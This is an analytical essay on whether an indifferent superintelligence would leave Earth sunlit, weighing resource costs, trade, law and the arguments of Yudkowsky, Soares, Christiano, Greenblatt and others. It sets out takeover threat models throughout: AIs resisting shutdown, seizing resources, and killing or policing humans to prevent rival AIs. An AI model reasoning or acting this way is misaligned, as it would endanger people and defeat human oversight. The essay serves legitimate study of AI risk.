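# Would a superintelligent optimizer spend resources on beings too weak to trade with it?

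## The question and the terms it needs

Whether a superintelligent AI would leave any resources to human beings is an open question in the theory of AI risk. A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, and the question is about one that controls so much that people can neither trade with it nor threaten it. In the standard case, such an AI is about to surround the Sun with a Dyson swarm, a mass of collectors that captures most of the star's light, and it can choose whether to leave a gap that keeps Earth lit. Without the gap, everyone on Earth would die. Earth intercepts about half a billionth of the Sun's light, so the AI would lose almost no energy by leaving a gap just wide enough for the planet.

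*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, responds to people who hold that the solar system is so large that superintelligences will have no use for Earth. Yudkowsky argues that an AI that spares Earth has slightly less of everything it wants, so it has no reason to do so unless it has some fondness for what lives there. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), argues that because sparing humanity would take so few resources, even a very faint preference about humanity could decide whether the AI does it. Both agree that sparing Earth would take few resources, but they disagree about what kind of agent the AI would be.

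### Hume's powerless creatures

David Hume considered a version of the problem in 1751. In *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, he imagines a rational species living among human beings but so much weaker in body and mind that it could never resist us or make us feel its resentment. He thinks the laws of humanity would bind us to give such creatures "gentle usage", but that we would owe them nothing in justice. They would have no property rights against us, and only our compassion and kindness would limit what we took.

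This follows from Hume's view that justice exists because it is useful. People of similar power all gain from rules of property, since each gives up the chance to seize things in return for security. Hume argues that the rules lapse after a shipwreck, because keeping them no longer secures anybody's life. Where nature gives everyone more than enough, nobody would think of making such rules. Great inequality of power also removes their usefulness, since the stronger party can break the rules without inconvenience and gains nothing by keeping them.

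So the weak have two possible protections, mutual advantage and care. Mutual advantage protects anyone who can reward restraint or punish its absence. Care protects anyone whose fate matters to the powerful, even if they have nothing to offer. Hume's creatures can rely only on care, and humans facing a superintelligence in control of the solar system would seem to be in the same position. Hume could at least assume that the powerful party had humane feelings, because it was human, but he did not think those feelings were reliable. He writes that Europeans imagined themselves to be as far above the Indians as men are above animals, and threw off the restraints of humanity along with those of justice.

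But Hume says that although men have the physical strength to keep up their tyranny over women, women commonly use social skill and charm to break the men's alliance. So being weaker is not enough to put someone in the position of his imagined species, which must have no leverage of any kind.

### Terms

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. He leaves open how anyone would build it. The definition covers the system's abilities but not what goals it has, or whether it has any.

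An optimizer is a system that searches for options that rank high by some criterion. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) defines the term more strictly, requiring that the system also contain an explicit representation of its objective. The paper uses a bottle cap as an example of something that isn't an optimizer. The cap is very good at keeping water in a bottle, but its designer, not the cap, did the searching.

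The answer depends heavily on what the optimizer's criterion ranks. A route planner ranks routes and a chess program ranks moves, but neither ranks possible solar systems. A world optimizer ranks states of the world at large, and can always do a little better by its criterion with more resources. A problem-solver finds excellent answers to the questions it is given and has no preferences about the world beyond the answer. Either could be superintelligent, but only the world optimizer has a standing reason to acquire more resources, including any sunlight it doesn't already have.

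An indifferent AI places no value, positive or negative, on human survival itself, so it ranks two plans equally if they differ only in whether people live. Weak beings are those that can neither hinder a powerful agent nor offer it anything it cannot get elsewhere with fewer resources. Weakness is relative to a particular agent at a particular time, so people are not yet weak relative to an AI that still depends on power stations and chip factories they run.

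### Two theses about intelligence and goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, stated in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go together with more or less any final goal. If so, an AI would not be kind just because it was intelligent. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which can serve any end. A superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay or calculating the decimals of pi. One objection is that a great mind would discover moral truths and be moved by them. Bostrom answers that a system could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp those truths. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and who may be irrational but could still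 plan well.

Bostrom allows some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. More important here, the thesis concerns what is possible. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as impractical mathematical constructions and as physically possible machines. Neither version gives the probability that an AI built by a real company will be indifferent to people. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, suggests that a system trained to have human-like goals may end up with something close to them, much as image generators learned to draw faces that almost always have noses. The orthogonality thesis is compatible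 with that. It rules out inferring kindness from intelligence alone, but it doesn't justify inferring indifference.

The instrumental convergence thesis is about the means agents use to reach their goals. Omohundro (2008) introduced the idea with a chess-playing robot that, without special precautions, would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources with no regard for anyone's safety. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the published transcript of a short lecture on that paper, explains the reasoning. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so by its own values it should prevent that. If its goal were changed, it would stop pursuing its present goal, so it should protect that goal. Space, time, matter and free energy help with almost any project, so it should acquire them. Bostrom generalizes that certain intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a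 wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He adds better technology to Omohundro's examples. He also avoids Omohundro's word "drives" because it suggests an inner urge, noting that people file tax returns for instrumental reasons but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

Agents can therefore come into conflict without being hostile to each other. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. The goals are compatible, since everything could be a red cube, but if both projects might fail for lack of energy, the two people are probably still in conflict.

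Bostrom thinks that an unrivalled superintelligence could have a use for unlimited resources, even when its goal looks modest. Once an AI can build self-replicating space probes, it can collect the resources of a large part of the universe with one successful launch, so even slight benefits would justify the launch. An AI that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to build better defences for it. An AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep checking, indefinitely, that there were 32. This last example assumes that the AI maximizes its expected success and so keeps checking, because another check could always make it slightly surer. It also assumes that the AI has nothing better to do and that the extra checks have no relevant downside.

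Bostrom also names exceptions, such as agents without cheap technology and agents that face rivals of similar power. Grace adds agents with easily satisfied goals and agents that care only about the near future. Omohundro's robot also differs from an ordinary chess program, because it has a goal concerning events in the world and chooses among actions in the world. A program that only ranks moves on a board will not resist shutdown, because resisting shutdown is not one of the moves it ranks. Omohundro believes that almost every sufficiently powerful system will converge on the robot's kind of architecture through learning and self-improvement. Much of the dispute depends on this further claim.

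### The argument in four premises

With these terms, the case for expecting the AI to take the light can be set out as follows.

1. The AI is a world optimizer: its criterion ranges over the world at large, and more resources always let it do a little better.
2. The AI is indifferent: it gives human survival no weight.
3. Humans are weak: they can offer or threaten nothing that matters to the AI, and nobody else does so on their behalf.
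4. Taking what humans use is cheap: it costs the AI less than it yields.

Therefore the AI leaves them nothing.

A little notation shows how the premises fit together. Let *g* be what the AI gains by taking the resources humans live on, and *k* what the taking costs it. Let *w* be the value it places on human survival, and *t* the value to it of whatever payment it would receive, or penalty it would escape, by sparing them. The AI spares humans if

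*w* + *t* > *g* − *k*.

Premise 1 makes *g* greater than zero. Premises 2 and 3 set *w* and *t* to zero, and premise 4 makes *k* smaller than *g*. The left side is then zero and the right side is positive, so the AI takes everything. This holds however small *g* is, which is why Yudkowsky thinks the size of the solar system is irrelevant. But if *w* is even slightly above zero, the size of *g* matters. Christiano guesses that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, in which case a concern of about that strength would be enough for the AI to spare them.

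A threat that humans pose to an AI can count towards either *g* or *t*. Soares argues that people who have built one superintelligence might build another, and that an AI may find it easier to remove them than to guard against that. The danger would then add to *g* and do humans no good. A threat counts towards *t* only when the AI avoids the harm by leaving people alone and cannot avoid it more easily by getting rid of them.

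Holders of the five main positions accept different premises. Those who hold that an indifferent optimizer spares nothing regard the conclusion as correct for any AI that meets all four premises. Those who expect trade or law to protect humans deny premise 3 or 4, because they think humans will still have something to sell or that seizing their property would damage institutions the AIs need. Those who expect slight care, meaning a willingness to spend a tiny share of resources on what existing weak beings want, deny premise 2. Those who think a third party, such as a distant civilization that values human life, would offer the optimizer something in exchange for sparing humans deny the second half of premise 3. Those who hold that intelligence does not imply optimizing the world deny premise 1.

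Someone can accept the inference without predicting that real AIs will kill us. Soares says repeatedly that his post explains only why a truly indifferent AI would do so, and that the claim that real AIs will be indifferent needs a separate argument. People could also be in danger even if one of the premises is false. Christiano thinks it is possible that an AI would kill humans incidentally, for their resources, but less likely than several other ways AI could kill them. These include a war between AI systems in which each side needs to grow quickly, and killings during a takeover, an outcome in which AIs that humans do not control hold effectively all power.

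### Extinction, survival without power, and a good future

Discussions of takeover often conflate three outcomes: human extinction, survival without power, and a good future. In survival without power, people live, perhaps comfortably, on whatever the AIs allow them and have no say over the rest. In a good future, humanity flourishes and has a real part in deciding what happens. A gap in the Dyson swarm would prevent extinction but would not by itself bring about a good future, because a population that lives on half a billionth of the Sun's output, and only as long as another agent allows it, is still in the position of Hume's creatures.

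Estimates are hard to compare unless we know which outcome each one covers. Christiano thinks the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths is closer to 50 percent than 99 percent, but billions of deaths could still leave survivors. Another participant in the same thread estimates that if a misaligned AI takes over, there is about a 40 percent chance that more than half of all people die and about a 20 percent chance that more than 99 percent die. That participant does not count people as killed if an AI preserves everyone's brain and revives them later. Soares would count it as death if the AI replaced humanity with an improved facsimile. He treats humans being confined to the solar system with a low level of technology as a separate outcome, which he considers unlikely.

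The participants also disagree about how much the difference between extinction and powerless survival matters. Soares says he has not thought deeply about it because he cares mainly about the fate of the universe as a whole, and by that measure a takeover is a disaster whether or not a few billion people survive. Christiano also cares a lot about whether humanity builds a flourishing civilization, and he considers the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10 percent or 90 percent. A third participant objects that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so anyone who tells them they will almost certainly die should mean it literally. Soares replies that many people do say they have these preferences, but he suspects they would change their minds on reflection.

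## The case that an indifferent optimizer spares nothing

Soares and Yudkowsky both argue that an AI indifferent to humans would take everything humans need to survive, even if it gained little from doing so. Their argument is about a world optimizer, since a problem-solver would have no use for the extra sunlight.

### A small cost is still a cost

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares considers the suggestion that an AI would leave Earth alone and mine asteroids, since Earth has so little energy compared with the rest of the universe. He replies that the AI can take Earth's living matter as well as the asteroids and the Sun, so Earth is worth taking whenever it yields more energy than the AI uses to collect it. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of the biosphere releases about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. An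 AI could use that energy to think faster or improve its space probes.

These amounts are very small compared with the Sun. If Soares's figure held for the whole planet, burning the biosphere would release about as much energy as the Sun emits in less than a hundredth of a second. The matter in human bodies is worth even less, since eight billion people make up less than a ten-trillionth of Earth's mass. But the gains are still greater than zero, and an indifferent AI places no value on what it would destroy to get them. Even if it ignored Earth completely, it could freeze the planet by enclosing the Sun.

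Soares also responds to the objection that humans haven't killed all the cows. He thinks we keep cows largely because we can't yet turn their matter into something more useful to us, and that their numbers might collapse once laboratories can grow meat. The number of horses fell dramatically after cars arrived, and he says the rest remain because some people like having them around. An AI that liked having humans around would also keep some, but it wouldn't be indifferent to them.

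Yudkowsky makes the same point with a billionaire. In the essay, which MIRI, his institute, reposted from Twitter, he supposes that Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, has $170 billion. The fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth, applied to that fortune, is $77.18. Arnault can afford to give away $77, but nobody can count on getting it from him just because he is rich. He would pay if he wanted what the money would achieve. Yudkowsky adds that even if Arnault spent $77 at random on one thing after another, he would run out of money before reaching three billion things, and there are far more possible things than that, so random spending would almost certainly miss any particular cause.

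Yudkowsky claims only that this comparison refutes the argument that humans would be safe because the solar system is large. He also believes that AI companies don't know how to make an AI care about people, but he says this needs a separate, longer argument. If they did know how, he says, the solar system wouldn't have to be large, because a fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth would be enough to keep everyone alive.

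Commenters on the essay objected that Arnault is a poor example because he has given around $100 million to charity, so it would have been right to predict that such a rich man would spare a little for the less fortunate. Yudkowsky says he isn't denying that Arnault has done good. According to one commenter, an earlier version of the essay used Bill Gates and acknowledged that Gates gives to charity, but for his own purposes and not to whoever asks. The objection shows that the comparison is weak evidence about how powerful agents usually behave, since real billionaires care about many things, but it doesn't affect the logical point, because Arnault's gifts went to things he had some reason to support.

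Another commenter argued that Arnault refuses strangers because there are billions of them, whereas the AI would have to spare only one Earth. The commenter thought Arnault would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction. Someone replied by imagining a much later AI that sees humans as one of its many predecessors and thinks each earlier generation of AI has a better claim to a planet than humans do. But the number of claims would matter only to an AI that wanted to help somebody, because an indifferent AI would refuse them all.

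### What it would cost to keep Earth lit

Earth's radius *R* is about 6.4 million metres, and its distance *d* from the Sun is about 150 billion metres. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of area π*R*², while at Earth's distance sunlight has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*². Earth therefore intercepts

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

of the Sun's light. This is the cost of a gap that is exactly as wide as Earth and always lies between Earth and the Sun.

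Earth moves, however, so a hole that stayed in one place would line up with it only briefly each year. A simple solution is to keep a band open along the whole of Earth's orbit. The band is 2*R* wide and 2π*d* long, so it covers

(2*R* × 2π*d*) / 4π*d*² = *R* / *d* ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁵

of the sphere. That is nearly 100,000 times as much light, and it would raise the price in the Arnault comparison from $77 to about $7 million. The AI could avoid most of this cost if each collector turned edge-on only when it was about to shade Earth.

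Both calculations treat the Sun as a point, but it is about a hundred times as wide as Earth. A swarm close to the Sun would therefore need a much larger opening to let light from the whole solar disc reach Earth. Most of the light through that opening would miss Earth, and collectors farther out could catch it. The AI would need this extra machinery, but the energy it gave up could stay close to the original figure.

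Keeping people alive without natural daylight would take much less energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky puts the requirement for all of humanity at 800 gigawatts. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so this is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of its output. The same share of Arnault's fortune would be a small fraction of a cent. The 800-gigawatt figure is a minimum, because it leaves out the energy needed to grow food and to heat and light living spaces. Even if those needs multiplied the total by a thousand, it would be only about two trillionths of the Sun's output.

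A gap in the swarm would not keep Earth habitable, because the swarm would also give off heat. According to *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023), a Dyson sphere must radiate all the energy it consumes as waste heat, unless it sends some out in another form, such as radio waves. A swarm inside Earth's orbit would therefore glow in the infrared with almost the full power of the Sun. Earth would receive its normal sunlight through the gap and roughly the same amount of energy again as infrared. A planet's absolute temperature rises with the fourth root of the energy it absorbs, so doubling that energy raises the temperature by about 19 percent. Earth radiates to space at about 255 kelvin, so it would warm by nearly 50 degrees Celsius, before accounting for changes in clouds or water vapour.

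Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, studied this problem for a sphere made of solar cells. He found that the sphere would have to extend beyond Earth's orbit for life on Earth to survive and the cells to stay cool enough to work efficiently. Earth would still get warmer and need some form of temperature control. He also considered a partial sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun. It would collect 4 percent of the Sun's power and warm Earth by less than 3 degrees, but require 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon.

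A superintelligence might find methods that use fewer resources, such as pointing its radiators away from Earth or placing a filter near the planet that reflects infrared and lets visible light through. Either would still use some resources beyond the lost light. Natural daylight would therefore require giving up at least 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, and keeping Earth habitable would require somewhat more.

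### The cost of delay

Christiano thinks people worry too much about the Dyson swarm. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he says the by-products of rapid industrialization are a much more important and more plausible threat to Earth's climate. An AI has to build up its industry before it can surround the Sun, and its first factories will be on Earth.

Heat alone would limit how far that industry could grow without harming people. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) examines how a civilization's energy use warms its planet, and finds that bringing in extra sunlight with mirrors or panels in space would warm it further. Humanity now uses energy at about one ten-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches Earth. If that use doubled every month, it would equal the incoming sunlight in a little over thirteen months, and Earth would become dangerously hot well before then.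 An AI that wanted to protect people would have to limit its growth on Earth or move it into space earlier than it otherwise would, which could slow it down.

Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would delay the AI by something more like a month than a year. He thinks the delay would be hours or days under the much faster course of development that he associates with MIRI and finds implausible. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, similarly expects a delay of probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. He thinks this delay is probably the AI's main loss of resources from keeping people physically alive.

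Delay matters more than lost sunlight to an AI that could eventually reach roughly 10²¹ stars. If it gave up the Sun's entire output forever, it would lose only about 10⁻²¹ of those resources, apart from any delay this caused at the start. But the expansion of the universe is constantly carrying galaxies out of reach, and Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, puts that loss at about one part in five billion per year.

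His figure can be checked with a short calculation. Something that left now at the speed of light could eventually reach places that are now up to about 16.5 billion light-years away, and this limit shrinks by about one light-year every year. Volume varies with the cube of distance, so the reachable volume shrinks each year by about

3 / 16.5 billion ≈ 1 / 5.5 billion.

At Ord's rate, the AI would lose about one part in 60 billion of everything it could reach by delaying a month. That is between the billionth and the trillionth that Christiano guessed, and it agrees with Greenblatt's estimate of well under a billionth. The AI would lose a trillionth in just under two days and a billionth in five years. Stars also burn fuel during the delay, but stars like the Sun last about ten billion years, so this adds a yearly loss of only about one part in ten billion.

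| What the AI gives up | Share of the Sun's output | Share of all reachable resources |
|---|---|---|
| Energy for eight billion human bodies | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻³⁶ |
| The sunlight that Earth intercepts | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻³¹ |
| A band along Earth's whole orbit | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| One month of expansion | – | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| One year of expansion | – | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The last column treats every reachable star as equal to the Sun, so it gives only rough magnitudes. Ord's figure supports the conversion from time into resources, but the estimate of a month is a guess about how fast an economy run by superintelligences would grow and how much of its early growth would have to take place on Earth. Even if that guess is wrong by a factor of ten, the share of resources lost would still be less than a billionth.

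The amount of resources needed also depends on what the AI preserves. Greenblatt thinks preserving Earth's environment would take the most, though probably still less than a billionth of all resources. The AI could use less by keeping people in shelters while its industry boiled the oceans. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might take about a trillionth, or less. Greenblatt counts this as survival only for people who would accept it on reflection.

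Such small shares can still be large amounts. If the AI delayed by a month, it would lose the equivalent of more than ten billion stars. If it values each additional star as much as the last, it has a strong reason not to wait unless waiting gets it something it wants more.

These estimates assume that the AI is patient and has no serious rivals. If it discounted the future by 10 percent a year, it would lose nearly 1 percent of the total value by waiting a month. Greenblatt lists such impatience as one reason a very small concern for people might not save them, but adds that an impatient AI would also gain less from taking over and be more willing to make deals with humans. Rivalry can also make delay worse for the AI. Christiano points out that growing a few days faster gains a society as a whole almost nothing in the long run, but could give one competitor a much larger share of the total.

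### Humans as a source of rival AIs

Soares's second reason for an indifferent AI to kill people is that they might build a rival superintelligence. This reason applies even if the AI has no use for their energy or matter. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he considers whether the AI could monitor people instead, but thinks killing them would be much easier. The monitoring would have to catch every attempt to build a rival while clever people tried to evade it.

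Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about advanced AI, replied in the comments that guarding people would take few resources. He thinks that several superintelligent AI police for each human would not use much energy compared with human bodies, and would take far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources. The police could also help run the humans' habitat. They would need no special technology, since they would be copies of the same AI and robotic systems that protected everything else in the AI's society.

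Shulman's point holds even with a much larger budget. If the AI used a megawatt to guard each person, ten thousand times what a human body uses, it would need 8 × 10¹⁵ watts in total, or about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of the Sun's output. It could also concentrate on the advanced chips and data centres that people would need to build a rival. Christiano similarly estimates that even a moderately advanced civilization could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humanity to much less than one in a billion by spending much less than a trillionth of its resources.

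This reply is most convincing for an AI that already has a large industry. An AI that has only begun to take over may have few machines and may depend on power stations and data centres that people can attack. Christiano accepts that killing most humans might then be the easiest way to win. Greenblatt also thinks a takeover by less powerful AIs would probably kill a larger share of people, because a weaker AI would find it harder to be sure of success without killing more of them.

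Even if a very powerful AI could guard people with few resources, that does not fully answer Soares. An indifferent AI would choose whichever took fewer resources, guarding people or killing them. Guarding uses resources for as long as there are people to guard, whereas killing them ends that need. Shulman's reply does establish that fear of a rival need not outweigh even a weak reason to keep people alive.

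### What follows if the AI is indifferent

Some critics accept that the argument holds for an AI that meets all four premises. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, who wanted him to address Christiano's view, called this obvious. Greenblatt grants that if AIs held effectively all power and had neither a motive of their own nor an outside incentive to keep humans alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But he puts the chance of human extinction after a takeover at only about 25 percent, largely because he expects the AIs to have at least a small motive to keep people alive.

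Soares and Yudkowsky's argument that a small loss of resources is still a loss does not by itself show that a real AI would meet those premises. Soares asserts, without arguing for it in his post, that making an AI care even slightly about people, and keep caring as it becomes much more capable and reflective, is almost as hard as the entire problem of aligning AI with human values. Yudkowsky acknowledges that his case depends on at least one superintelligence trying to take all the sunlight instead of stopping at a few gigawatts. His reasons for expecting this do not depend on how little sunlight Earth needs. The main one is that companies profit from AIs that work tenaciously on hard problems.

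Estimates of the resources an AI would use to spare people let us calculate how much it would have to care about them to do so, but these estimates too leave open whether it would care that much.

Another commenter objected to the Arnault comparison because someone who asks Arnault for $77 wants a gift, whereas humans would be asking to keep sunlight they already have. The commenter suggested a scenario in which Arnault seizes a company that makes $77 a year from its founder and expands it until it makes $170 billion a year. The founder then asks for a pension of $77 a year to avoid starving. The commenter expected the real Arnault to agree, but accepted that a superintelligence might not.

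This version makes the request much more sympathetic, because most people think taking something from its owner is worse than refusing to give it. But the AI gains the same from the sunlight either way. If it objected to taking things from their owners, it would have a motive that protected people, even if it placed no value on their survival as such. Soares and Yudkowsky describe an AI with no motive of that kind.

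Sparing Earth would also take continuing effort. An AI that built a complete swarm of solar collectors and ignored Earth would leave it in the dark. To keep people alive, it would have to plan a gap that lets sunlight through, prevent broken or drifting collectors from blocking it, and keep the swarm's heat off the planet for as long as anyone lived there.

Prior possession could still matter practically to an indifferent AI. People defend what they already have, and other powerful agents may object to a seizure if they rely on the same property rules. In the earlier notation, either response would raise *k*, what the AI would lose by taking what humans have, and the AI would leave humans alone if *k* exceeded *g*.

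## The case that trade and law protect the weak

An AI that doesn't care about people might still leave them alone, because it could gain more by trading with them than by robbing them. This argument applies only to an AI that wants resources, since one that only solves problems would have no reason to buy or sell.

### Comparative advantage and its limits

Under David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, a country can gain by trading with another that is worse at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two imaginary countries. In Freedonia, 10 hotdogs take 6 hours of work and 15 buns take 4 hours. In Sylvania, each of those batches takes 10 hours. Each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Working alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia sends Sylvania 30 buns in exchange for 15 hotdogs, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs in 25 hours, and Sylvania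 makes 45 hotdogs in 45 hours. Each country still gets 30 hotdogs and 30 buns but works fewer hours.

Both countries gain from trade because they give up different amounts of one food to make the other. To make one more hotdog, Freedonia gives up 2.25 buns, while Sylvania gives up 1.5. Any price between those two figures benefits both, and in the example they trade at two buns per hotdog.

The calculation assumes that the Sylvanians keep their land. Suppose that Freedonia has spare workers but too little land, and that its workers are as productive in Sylvania as at home. In the 45 hours that Sylvanians needed to make 45 hotdogs, Freedonians could make 75. Settlers who ate what the Sylvanians used to eat would spend 26 of those hours feeding themselves, and in the other 19 they could make more than 31 hotdogs to send home. Trade brought Freedonia only 15 hotdogs, in exchange for 30 buns.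 Freedonia does better by seizing the land, unless the conquest itself uses too many resources. An AI would resemble a Freedonia with spare workers, because it can copy itself as long as it has chips and power to run the copies.

The general condition follows from the earlier notation. If the AI is indifferent, *w* is zero, and it spares people only if

*t* > *g* − *k*.

Trade protects the weak only while their output is worth more to the strong than the best other use of the resources that keep them alive, or while seizing those resources would use up the extra value the strong could get from them.

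Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if Earth could use its sunlight to produce more of what a superintelligence values than the superintelligence could produce with the same sunlight. Earth receives roughly 20 megawatts of sunlight per person. People could live on far less, but if an AI kept the whole planet sunlit only for human labor, each worker would have to be more useful to it than a machine running on 20 megawatts. Yudkowsky adds that a sale also depends on the buyer's alternatives. Someone who hopes to sell Bernard Arnault a biscuit for $77 needs him to value it that much and to have no cheaper way of getting one.

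Horses are his example of workers whose upkeep came to exceed their value. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Ricardo's law still applied to them. There must have been some work at which a horse's disadvantage against a tractor was smallest, but that work did not pay for the hay and pasture. One weakness of the comparison is that horses never owned the pasture and could not sell it, sue for it or live on the rent. Humans now own nearly everything, so much of the case for trade depends on whether that ownership would last.

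Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that we don't trade with them because we can't tell them what we want or what we would give for it. An AI could tell us, which weakens the comparison with ants that people often use to doubt that an AI would trade with us. Grace says ants could do a lot of work that we would gladly pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings. We can't get most of this work by force, because all we can do to ants is kill them and take their dirt. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, and she guesses that $5 a day would hire them. For that they could probably keep a small cafeteria floor free of crumbs.

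Grace's argument shows that weakness alone does not rule out trade, but it offers humans only limited comfort. She acknowledges that ants can do things we can't, whereas AI systems will probably be able to do everything people do at some point. Keeping ants also takes very few resources. A colony lives in soil we mostly have no other plans for, so it could pass the test above by doing very little.

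### Compromise and law

If an AI would gain from having what humans own, peace depends on how much the AI would stand to lose by taking it. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who has worked at the research group Epoch AI, argues that war usually involves greater losses than compromise. An AI that wants paperclips can earn money and buy them. If it tries to take over the world, it may fail and be destroyed, and each ally it recruits makes it more likely that someone will discover the plan. He also expects AIs to arise within an existing economy, surrounded by laws, companies and other AIs. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) proposes giving unaligned AIs legal freedoms, so that they can pursue their goals openly and legally and have less reason to deceive people or escape.

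The amount an AI would lose by going to war with humans, *k*, also limits how much humans could keep, because the AI will not accept a settlement that leaves it worse off than war. If humans' resources are worth 100 to the AI and it would lose 5 in a war, humans can keep at most 5, which may not be enough to live on. The AI's power would probably keep growing after the settlement, which would lower *k* and give the AI a reason to renegotiate. Barnett doubts that *k* would ever be exactly zero, but he allows that the argument may fail if a single agent becomes vastly more powerful than the rest of the world combined.

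Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, work out the legal side of this idea in more detail in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They begin with an AI that is about as capable as people and has somewhat different goals. Under present law, a company owns the AI and will want to shut it down or retrain it once the company discovers that the AI's goals differ. Like Omohundro's chess-playing robot, the AI has a reason to resist, and its resistance gives people a stronger reason to destroy it. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked.

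One proposal would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract between humans and AIs not to exterminate each other would be useless, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. But a court could still enforce an ordinary contract. For example, if people sold an AI some computing time in exchange for a cancer treatment and either side cheated, a court could order the cheater to pay. Each exchange leaves both sides slightly richer and able to trade again.

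In their model, a side that attacks an unprepared opponent gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. A round of honest trade gives each side only 3, but they can repeat it, and after 1,667 rounds each has earned more than 5,000. Each side then does best by keeping the peace if it expects the other to do the same, but it still does better by attacking if it expects an attack.

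Two of the model's assumptions favour peace. The first is that neither side discounts the future. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean that trade needed more rounds to win, but this holds only if the discount is very small. If each side multiplies the value of the next round by *δ*, even an endless series of trades is worth only

3 / (1 − *δ*),

which exceeds 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994. If a round lasts a day, this allows a discount of about 20 percent a year. If a round lasts a year, it allows a discount of only 0.06 percent a year.

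The model also treats victory as a one-time gain, but the winner would keep using the captured land and power stations, and so would gain from them in every later round. Trade is better for the AI in the long run only if the AI gains more per round from it than it could from using the same resources without people, which is the hotdog problem again.

Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme would fail if human labour lost its value, but they think this could take longer than most people expect. They imagine an AI whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible. If it is short of chips, it may prefer to have people maintain its servers, because computing used to steer a repair robot can't be used to find primes. People don't need chips to live, so the AI can give them food, energy or vaccine formulas in return, and this could remain true however intelligent it became. If it is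 short of energy, however, people use up the energy it needs, and Salib and Goldstein say it would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve.

Filan (2025), in *44 – Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, an interview with Salib for the podcast AXRP, suggested that humans and AIs might both foresee a time when AIs are so powerful that they would simply take what humans have. Humans would then want to strike before that time, the AIs would want to strike before the humans did, and the war would start early. Salib agreed that this would happen if the end of trade were predictable and near. He hopes that both sides will remain unsure when trade will stop being worthwhile, and that the law can influence what happens in the meantime, for instance by making an AI's rights conditional on its compliance with rules that slow further AI progress. He also said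 that the model applies only to AIs of moderate power, because an AI with little to fear from a war is not in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Thompson's four cases

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson considers much stronger AIs. He supposes that a superintelligence gives human welfare no weight and wants zinc to make paperclips, and that humans own the zinc. He then removes humanity's protections one at a time.

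In the first case, governments can still punish the AI. The AI would most like to steal the zinc unpunished, but it would rather buy the zinc than be punished for stealing it. It therefore buys the zinc as long as it expects people to carry out the punishment, which they will do if punishing the AI harms them less than putting up with the theft.

In the second case, no government can punish the AI, but there are other AIs of equal strength nearby. If the local AI takes everything, people move part of their zinc production into a rival's territory. Suppose that it gets *S* in the first period by taking everything and *L* in each later period, after people have fled, whereas it could get *T* in every period by taking only part of the zinc. It will hold back if

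*δ*(*S* − *L*) ≥ *S* − *T*,

where *δ* is again the weight it gives to the next period. With *S* = 10, *T* = 6 and *L* = 2, for example, it holds back if it values the next period at least half as much as the present one. This case requires a rival that would take less from the newcomers. Thompson suggests that a rival might have less use for zinc or be more benevolent, but nothing in the model guarantees that such a rival exists.

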